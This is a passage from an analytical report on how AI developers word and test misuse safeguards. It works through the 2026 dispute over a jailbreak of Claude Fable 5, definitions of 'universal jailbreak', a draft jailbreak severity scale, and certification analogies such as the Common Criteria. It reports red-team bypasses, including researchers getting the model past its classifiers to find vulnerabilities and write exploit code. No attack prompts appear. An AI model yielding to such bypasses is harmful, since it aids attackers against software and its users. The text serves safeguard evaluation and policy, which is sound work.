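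Anthropic's list of cyber uses is the most useful entry. It shows that a developer can publish the pathways its safeguards cover in detail without giving attackers instructions. In the same account, Anthropic does not specify who the attackers are. It observes that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ by context, especially who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but the classifiers mostly lack this information.

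A developer may put an element missing from one document in another, so readers have to combine them. The documents also change. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. The two differ in their safeguards, so the wrong name on a safeguard result could reverse its meaning. Anthropic recorded the correction in a changelog, so readers can see what it altered.

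A developer can publish many results without stating a criterion for judging them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which expert teams worked on biological problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. The exercise measured capability, but the same question applies to any safeguard test whose pass mark the developer hasn't published.

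### Four meanings of "universal jailbreak"

Developers and testers often report whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak, so whether a safeguard appears to have failed can depend on how they define the term. In 2025, Anthropic was most concerned about jailbreaks that obtain detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a domain. In 2026, Anthropic called a jailbreak universal if it unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of its requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that makes the assistant as useful to the attacker as an assistant without safeguards.

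Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak on 72 cyber requests, 18 on each of four subjects. The model answers 50 of them: all 18 about ransomware, 16 about exploits, 12 about spyware and 4 about sabotage. Each answer contains about 60% of the detail the model would give without safeguards.

| Definition | Is the jailbreak universal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most questions in a domain | Yes, if 60% of the detail is enough | It answers 69% of the requests |
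| A whole class of behaviours | Yes for ransomware, no for cyber misuse as a whole | The definition doesn't say how broad a class is |
| At least 75% of requests | No | It is four answers short of the 54 required |
| As good as no safeguards | No | It fails on 22 requests and loses detail on the rest |

A developer could therefore truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and a critic could truthfully report the opposite from the same results. In either case, a ransomware gang would get everything it asked for.

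In its 2025 report, Anthropic counts the four participants who answered all eight questions, but its definition of the kind of jailbreak it fears most requires answers to only a majority. Participants who answered five, six or seven in sufficient detail might also have found one, and Anthropic doesn't report how many did.

For Fable 5, Anthropic has started to treat universality as a matter of degree, making it one of four ratings in its draft severity scale. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but raters still need to agree on what counts as a separate task. A simpler remedy is to publish the result for each request, replacing the request with a general label if necessary. Readers could then apply whichever definition suits the attacker they have in mind.

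### Reviews of frameworks and model cards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

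Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, the quarter of the assessment that includes safeguards against misuse, Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27%, Meta 20% and xAI 5%. The standard is deliberately ambitious, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer is far behind its competitors. But most developers could improve a lot by adopting commitments that others have already made. A developer that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

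Stelling and colleagues' criteria are close to the missing parts of a safeguard claim. Under them, developers would state the maximum risk they will accept and pair each level of dangerous capability with a measurable level of protection. The second requirement would supply a success criterion and a maximum acceptable chance of success. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it accepts, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Meta scored highest on describing how harm might come about, with 41%. It publishes scenarios such as an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network, which are a good start on a list of covered pathways.

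These scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A developer could score well for having a threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high. The ranking also depends on which documents are counted. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to other assessments including safety research and model cards, while they looked only at frameworks. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after they had finished scoring the old one.

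Readers can't tell from a framework whether the developer follows it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a developer with good internal practices but a short public document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

Documents for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often give outsiders less to test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields about safety. A keyword search found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256 models. Such a search can overstate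 coverage, because it would count a card that mentioned biological weapons only to say that nobody had tested for them. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", that didn't describe a test procedure, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety gets worse. Such a warning contains no safeguard claim, so no test could refute it. By giving only a warning, the developer avoids promising protection that it can't maintain once other people run and modify the model.

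## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 showed that its safeguards had failed. Anthropic had published hundreds of pages about the model, but no claim specific enough to settle the question.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Flagged cybersecurity requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software.

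Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

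On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

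### Where the two accounts conflict

Reporters' accounts of that Friday come mostly from unnamed people on each side. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the administration first called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and provided no details of the threat.

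A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the administration, Anthropic dismissed the concerns and said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and said the company never refused to fix anything. Another source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

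The two sides also disagree about what the bypass unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The two sides may partly be describing different evidence, since Anthropic's detailed analysis covers only the Amazon report.

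Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read that report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had chosen to give her the report, but she didn't agree with the company on every point. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy, though she thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, and Moussouris writes that they also wanted the government to re-examine its analysis. Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

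### The return

On 26 June, Commerce let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block what the Amazon report described.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the letter that lifted the controls relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on release protocols, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls,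 told Congress that the original decision had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic writes that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose bypass had led the Secretary to act. The two views don't necessarily conflict, since safeguards can be stronger than any others and still have a weakness that an official won't accept. But the verdict is in Anthropic's words and doesn't specify an attacker, budget or success rate, so an outsider can't check it.

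### What Anthropic had promised at launch

In its system card, Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfectly robust. Amazon's call came less than three days after the release, so the bypass might seem to refute this expectation if the researchers started at the release and a narrow bypass counts as a failure.

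The same system card already contained a result that raised this problem. In a few hours, UK AISI had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete long tasks reliably. An official who considered any known bypass a failure could have objected on 9 June. Anthropic could have replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which its launch post defined as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

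| Element | Launch documents | What a fuller claim could have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Covered pathways | "Exploitation and offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense" | Whether finding simple flaws counts as a failure |
| Attackers and budget | Top experts, for "several days" | Whether a bypass within three days breaks the promise |
| Access modes | "Available everywhere", with Opus 4.8 taking over on most interfaces | Little, since neither side's public account turns on the route |
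| Evaluation protocol | Attempts and hours, many of them on a different model | How far the results apply to Fable 5 |
| Success criterion | No universal jailbreak found; some task-specific ones reported | Whether one narrow bypass matters |
| Validity conditions | A quick update if a universal jailbreak becomes public | What Anthropic must do after a private report of a narrow one |

The evaluation protocol had already confused people. Anthropic said in its launch post that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the public competition, with about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of effort, tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. CyberScoop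 then reported that the 1,000 hours were spent testing Fable 5.

The officials' complaint was largely about how Anthropic responded, so the missing promise about narrow jailbreaks mattered most to it. Anthropic could have stated how quickly it would investigate a report from a credible source and what finding would make it pause access. If officials had considered those terms too weak, they could have said so before the release.

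### The safety-margin argument

Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only a task that the classifiers block out of caution, and that the result was not new. It gave the same material to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

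This defence had some basis in the system card, which had already concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. A bypass that yields only what Opus 4.8 can do is consistent with that conclusion.

However, Anthropic explained the boundaries of its margin only after the dispute. At launch it said the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, but not which blocked requests it considered harmless. Its later explanations also do not fully fit the Amazon case. In the June post, Anthropic gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, a category one step more serious than the margin. In its July lists of uses, exploit development is high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Anthropic may be right that the demonstration was routine defensive work, but under its own lists the classifiers should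 have blocked it.

Anthropic's robustness tests also used a different success criterion from the one in its June defence. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the ability. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of these tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%. Anthropic counted those completions as successful attacks even though weaker models could do the same work. The tests measured whether the safeguards blocked what they should, which is close to the officials' concern, whereas the June defence depended on whether an attacker gained anything.

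The comparison with weaker models also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Weaker models' success on those doesn't show that the technique would fail on harder ones. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" could be true because nobody had tried it on a task that needs those capabilities.

Anthropic had a suitable test. In 250 trials on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 8.8%. A tester could run the same trials on the launch version of Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. A result near 9% would support Anthropic, and one near 88% would support the officials' claim that the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities. A result in between would show how much protection remained.

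A result near 9% might still not have satisfied the officials. One told Axios that other models don't threaten national security because they don't surpass the bar that Mythos set. On that view, only the safeguards keep a uniquely dangerous ability from the public, so an easy bypass is worrying even if it yields little, because the next one might yield more. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible, in which case a rule against every known bypass would keep every such model off the market. Commerce eventually allowed Fable 5 back with a classifier that, by Anthropic's account, misses some attempts, so it did not hold to such a rule. A fuller claim could have settled what the bypass yielded, but people would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

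### Checking the "over 99%" figure

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report "in over 99% of cases". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure. To check it, a reader needs to know what Anthropic counted as a case.

Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of cases or the number of misses. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 independent attempts would support the figure if all of them were blocked. With five misses, the test would need about 1,050 attempts.

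The variety of the cases matters too. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, but the figure applies to the narrower, specific technique. A classifier that had learned to recognise Amazon's wording could score 99% and still miss a paraphrase. A better test would use new code and wordings that Anthropic had kept out of training, then give attackers a fixed number of hours to adapt. It would also need graders to assess the misses, because Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the answer may contain information too vague to help an attacker.

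The figure also needs a false alarm rate beside it. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging but doesn't say how many more. At launch, the safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and an updated percentage would have partly shown how much the new classifier disrupts harmless work.

Fable 5 notifies users when a request goes to Opus 4.8, so anyone with the technique and an account could do some of this work without Anthropic's help by counting the notices. But Anthropic promised to keep adjusting the classifier to reduce false alarms, so a count made in August would not check the June figure.

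### The proposed severity scale

AI developers had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks like the one software companies have for vulnerabilities. Anthropic is drafting such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes, and the table shows them applied to the Amazon bypass.

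| Axis | Low score | High score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools achieve the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it found several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably high, since Moussouris found it easy |
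| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Public, or easy enough that it might as well be | Disputable at first; full once the press had described it |

The rater adds the scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise that level but not lower it. For example, a rater might raise it if the jailbreak had revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick repair was possible. This rule prevents a developer from lowering a high level afterwards, though the developer may still have chosen the scores.

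The capability score matters most because a zero ends the scoring at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline would therefore rate as informational on Anthropic's account, but far higher if it opened the model's full cyber abilities, as officials said. Using the scale would at least have directed both sides to the same measurable question, though it does not specify how many hard targets to try before scoring the gain as zero.

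Anthropic illustrates the axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and assuming no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today gets CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a rating means little without its date and the tools the rater compared the model with.

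Moussouris has criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Her criticism of such guardrails also applies to the scale, because none of its axes measures what defenders lose when a developer blocks a technique. A developer that used only the scale to decide on repairs would have no reason to consider that loss.

In December 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft, but the company may already be using the scale's terms. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1, using the name of the top level. If it meant CJS-4, the statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at CJS-3.

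## How security certification writes a claim

Anthropic and the officials who restricted Fable 5 disagreed about what its safeguards were supposed to stop, a disagreement that came up only after somebody had got past them. By contrast, governments that buy firewalls or operating systems often require the vendor to write down its security claim and a laboratory to test the product against that claim before the sale. Many use the Common Criteria, an international standard that, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), merged earlier Canadian, American and European standards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates. An evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel (2026) in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong. Patel evaluated network products at an accredited American laboratory,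 so the study is strongest on what evaluators there do.

### From product to certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the part of the product it wants evaluated, called the target of evaluation. Everything outside the boundary belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory doesn't test. For example, if a vendor leaves logins to the customer's own staff directory, the laboratory assumes the logins are secure. Patel warns that each such assumption may be reasonable, but that enough of them can greatly weaken the evaluation. AI developers draw a similar boundary when they leave theft of the model's weights out of a safeguard claim.

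Next the vendor writes a security target, which defines the scope of the evaluation and lists the security requirements the product meets. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document. Anthropic's July 2026 lists of the uses that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block would make a good start on a security target, but a complete one would also specify the attacker.

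A vendor that writes its own requirements could choose easy ones. Protection profiles limit this by setting standard requirements for a category of products. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* notes that the products' users usually develop these profiles. The profile for web browsers, for example, covers secure handling of cookies, deletion of browsing data and isolation of the process that displays web pages, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). The American scheme accepts only products that conform exactly to an approved profile, so a buyer can compare two certified browsers. Much of the world still grades evaluations by how closely a laboratory examined the product, which makes products harder to compare.

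The laboratory then sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. The result is the evaluated configuration, the only one the certificate covers. If the instructions are wrong, customers can't reproduce what the laboratory tested. Patel reports that even evaluators sometimes misconfigure a device so badly that they have to reset it to its factory settings.

For each requirement, a published methodology prescribes what the evaluator must check. Suppose a router's security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption methods. The evaluator offers them to the router one at a time. If the router accepts only nine, the claim is false and the vendor has to correct the document or the product. The evaluator also presents forged or broken credentials and checks that the router rejects them for the right reason, not because of an unrelated error. This can be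 hard to show, because the recorded traffic on an encrypted connection shows that the router refused but not why. Safeguard testers have the same difficulty. A chatbot that declines a harmful request because the formatting is odd might still answer the same request in plain words.

Finally, the laboratory sends its technical report to the national certification scheme, whose staff review the work. The scheme publishes the security target and a certification report, but the technical report stays private.

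### The sentence a certificate supports

This work supports one narrow statement. For a hypothetical router, it would read: "An accredited laboratory examined version 4.2, set up according to the vendor's certification guide, against the requirements in its security target. The laboratory followed the common methodology, and a national scheme reviewed its work." The statement doesn't cover version 4.3, features outside the boundary or a router set up differently, and it doesn't mean that the router has no vulnerabilities.

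This claim is easier to refute than OpenAI's description of Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", though it is much less impressive. A sceptic could buy version 4.2, follow the guide and look for a requirement that the router doesn't meet.

The certificate still leaves out a lot, because it records the same pass for every requirement. Patel explains that testing is easy when the router answers connections, since the evaluator controls the machine at the other end. When the router has to start the connection, testing is harder and covers less. A buyer can't see this difference on the certificate. A safeguard report could have the same fault if it gave one overall result for tests on thousands of chat messages and a few agents with tools.

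### How the attacker gets a score

Evaluators also search public sources for weaknesses that might affect the product and try to exploit them. How hard they must try depends on the attacker the vendor claims to resist. Common Criteria's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), rates an attack by adding points for five factors. The total, called the attack potential, is higher for attacks that are harder to carry out. The points below come from the 2022 edition, but ISO (2026) published a newer one in May 2026.

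The table shows scores for a hypothetical attack on a chatbot's safeguards, in which a team develops a universal jailbreak. The last column gives the scores for a novice who copies the jailbreak after the team publishes it.

| Factor | Published points | The team | The novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for over six months | Five weeks: 7 | An hour: 0 |
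| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | An expert: 6 | A layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Three weeks of access, 40 accounts: 4 | An afternoon, one account: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | Purpose-built attack software: 4 | A web browser: 0 |
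| Total | | 21 | 1 |

(The methodology counts the copies of a product that an attacker needs. For a hosted model, accounts are the nearest equivalent.)

A total of 0–9 counts as basic, 10–13 as enhanced-basic, 14–19 as moderate, 20–24 as high and 25 or more as beyond high. If the team's attack is the easiest one that works, the safeguards resist attackers with moderate potential but not high potential, so the developer would pass only if it had claimed moderate resistance or less. Once the jailbreak is public, the easiest attack scores 1, and the developer can't claim resistance even to basic attackers.

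Under this rule, a product fails if a single attack below the claimed level succeeds, however many other attacks it has resisted. This suits safeguards better than an average attack success rate, because real attackers will use the best jailbreak they can find. But a pass shows only that the evaluators didn't find an easier attack. Luck can also change the result. If the team had needed ten days instead of five weeks, the attack would have scored 16, and the developer could have claimed only enhanced-basic resistance. The Common Criteria methodology warns that its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

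The score leaves out motivation because, except in extreme cases, motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack. Clymer and colleagues have to make a similar estimate when they ask experts how long novices would persist. Attack potential avoids this problem by describing only how hard an attack is, so a reader can't infer from it how much harm to expect.

The single row for expertise fits AI misuse poorly, because two kinds of skill matter and a person may have only one of them, such as a biologist who knows nothing about jailbreaks. Anthropic counts the two separately in its draft severity scale, with offensive cyber expertise under capability gain and skill with language models under ease of weaponization. A developer that claims to stop "novices" should likewise say whether it means novices in the subject, in using language models, or in both.

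Anthropic's scale also rates what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, which attack potential doesn't measure. Under the Common Criteria, breaking a claimed requirement counts even if the attacker could have got the same thing from a competitor's product. If Anthropic had claimed in a security target that Fable 5 blocks exploit development, it couldn't have defended that claim against the Amazon bypass by showing that weaker models could write the same exploit. It would have had to show that the bypass took more effort than the claim allowed for.

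### Safes, cryptographic modules and AI models

Burglary ratings for safes specify the attacker's tools and working time. Under UL 687, an American standard, a safe rated TL-30 must withstand skilled testers with hand tools, drills, power saws and similar equipment for 30 minutes. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. A safe rated TRTL-60x6 must withstand those tools and cutting torches for 60 minutes on all six sides. The clock stops while the testers rest or change tools, so a real burglary would take longer.

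The UK AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours of expert work resembles a safe's time rating, but the institute didn't limit the experts to a fixed set of tools, and experts' tools improve. A burglar who has cut through one TL-30 safe also still needs most of the 30 minutes for the next, whereas anyone can reuse a published jailbreak in minutes. A time rating for safeguards therefore describes how long it takes to find a jailbreak, and the developer has to make a separate claim about how quickly it blocks one that becomes public.

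FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. It has four levels, defined mostly by the features a module must have. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but little physical protection. A Level 2 device must show when someone has tampered with it, and a Level 3 device must erase its keys when someone opens its cover. Level 4 adds protection on all sides and against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

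A laboratory can check quickly whether a device has a tamper seal, but a buyer who knows the seal is there still doesn't know how long an attacker would need. The equivalent safeguard claim would be "we run an input classifier, an output classifier and offline monitoring". An auditor could confirm this in a day, and it would be true even if all three were easy to evade.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, with rough limits on the attacker's people, time and money.

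| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
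| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

These descriptions are easier to understand than a score of 21, and a developer could adapt them for safeguards. But they are harder to test, because nobody can hire 1,000 world-class attackers for several years to check a claim about SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by listing measures instead. The preliminary draft requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connections. It also requires physical limits on how much data can leave the most protected areas, so that an attacker couldn't copy the weights out even if other defences failed. Links between sites need two encryption devices from different suppliers, each certified to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. An auditor could check all of these measures,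 but experts would have to judge whether together they would stop the SL5 attacker. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its facilities, whereas the Common Criteria rely on a national scheme.

SL5 concerns theft and sabotage, and the draft's network is for training and internal use. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still sell a chatbot that helps anyone make a weapon. Safeguard claims commonly assume that nobody has stolen the weights, and RAND's levels could make that assumption more precise. If a developer stated that it protects the weights at SL3, readers would know that its safeguard claim might not hold once a state has tried to steal them.

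The next table sets the four schemes against the slots of a safeguard claim.

| Slot | Common Criteria | TL-30 safe | FIPS 140-3 | RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attackers | A level of attack potential | Skilled testers | Mostly implied by the features | Five classes |
| M, access modes | Interfaces inside the boundary | Door and front face | The module's declared interfaces | Any route to the weights, including staff |
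| P, covered pathways | Breaches of listed requirements | Breaking in | Mainly exposure of keys | Theft of the weights |
| B, budget | Time, access and equipment, as points | 30 minutes with listed tools | None | People, time and money |
| S, success criterion | Any claimed requirement broken | Door open, or a hole of six square inches | A required feature is missing or doesn't work | The attacker obtains the weights |
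| V, version | One version in one configuration | One design of safe | A named version of the module | The organisation's current security |
| e, highest chance of success | None: pass or fail | None: pass or fail | None: pass or fail | None: SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the attacker |

None of the four gives a number for e. This matters little for a safe, because a second safe of the same design will resist attack about as well as the first. But a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, so a safeguard claim that used the pass-or-fail format would have to state how many tries the attacker gets.

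### Where a hosted model doesn't fit

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and a hosted model's version and configuration may both soon change. Owners of a certified router sometimes have to choose between installing a security patch and keeping the certified version. With a hosted service, the vendor makes this choice for every customer at once. If a developer retrains its classifiers every night, nobody can use the certified system the day after the certificate is issued.

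Patel considers two ways around this, but no scheme has made either workable. A laboratory could certify the process that produces each version and test a sample of the versions, or it could certify a stable core and let the rest change. Certifying the process seems more promising for safeguards, because developers already test new classifiers automatically. Those tests mostly contain known attacks, so outsiders would also have to attack some versions by hand. They could borrow from EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-length evaluations. According to iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance. Such an evaluation could fit into a release schedule, and its budget would be public from the start.

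Open-ended language is another difficulty, because an evaluator can't try every way of asking for help with a pathogen as they could try all twelve cipher suites. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert. Searching public sources for known weaknesses is also a much larger task for AI. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a proposed international standard that the British standards body published for comment, counts about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw.

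The proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25959, would help laboratories discard papers whose attacks are beyond the attacker in question. It would restate the five factors in terms that AI researchers use, such as the number of queries, the computing time on graphics processors and whether the attacker knows how the model works. Smart cards already have their own adapted table. A row for queries would have been useful for the UK institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, because the generic table poorly describes an attack that is cheap but conspicuous. BSI describes a table for image recognition, but according to *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), the editors are now also considering attacks on language models and AI agents.

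The most awkward difference between security products and misuse safeguards is in their users. A router that accepts a forged credential has failed no matter who sent it, but whether a chatbot's answer is a failure can depend on who asked. A security target can assume that the people who run a router are competent and honest, while a misuse safeguard exists because some users aren't. Smart cards are a closer precedent, since the person holding the card may be the one trying to break it. But a smart card protects secrets stored on it, and its maker doesn't have to predict what a thief will do with them. A certificate for safeguards could establish which answers a given kind of account can obtain, but not how much harm those answers cause.

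### A protection profile for misuse safeguards

The AI profiles and guidance that standards bodies are drafting deal mainly with attacks on AI systems, not with users who want harmful help. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. It builds on a draft European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which covers threats such as poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make errors. An ISO working draft, ISO/IEC 26160, would add notes on AI to the Common Criteria's assurance requirements and consider a new class of security requirements for AI functions. A misuse profile could use that class if the drafters make it broad enough.

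Work outside the Common Criteria comes closer. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard holds every developer to the same minimum, as a protection profile does, but covers only known or easily discovered techniques. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work and makes seven recommendations towards one. A full profile for biological misuse might look like the following example, whose entries are invented.

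| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans, in the chat app and the programming interface |
| Assumptions | Nobody below RAND's SL4 attackers has stolen the weights |
| Attackers | People without biology training, who either copy published jailbreaks or spend up to 100 hours developing their own |
| Requirements | Withhold useful answers to listed kinds of request; detect repeated attempts; block a public jailbreak within 48 hours |
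| Tests | New requests for each evaluation, attackers who adapt, and people who check the automatic grading |
| Evaluated configuration | An identifier attached to every answer, showing which version of the safeguards was active |
| Expiry | After three months, or at once if the developer changes a safeguard without repeating the tests |

The identifier adapts one of Patel's proposals, a command that makes a device report whether it is still in its evaluated configuration. A customer or researcher could use the identifier to tell whether a certificate applied to the answer they received.

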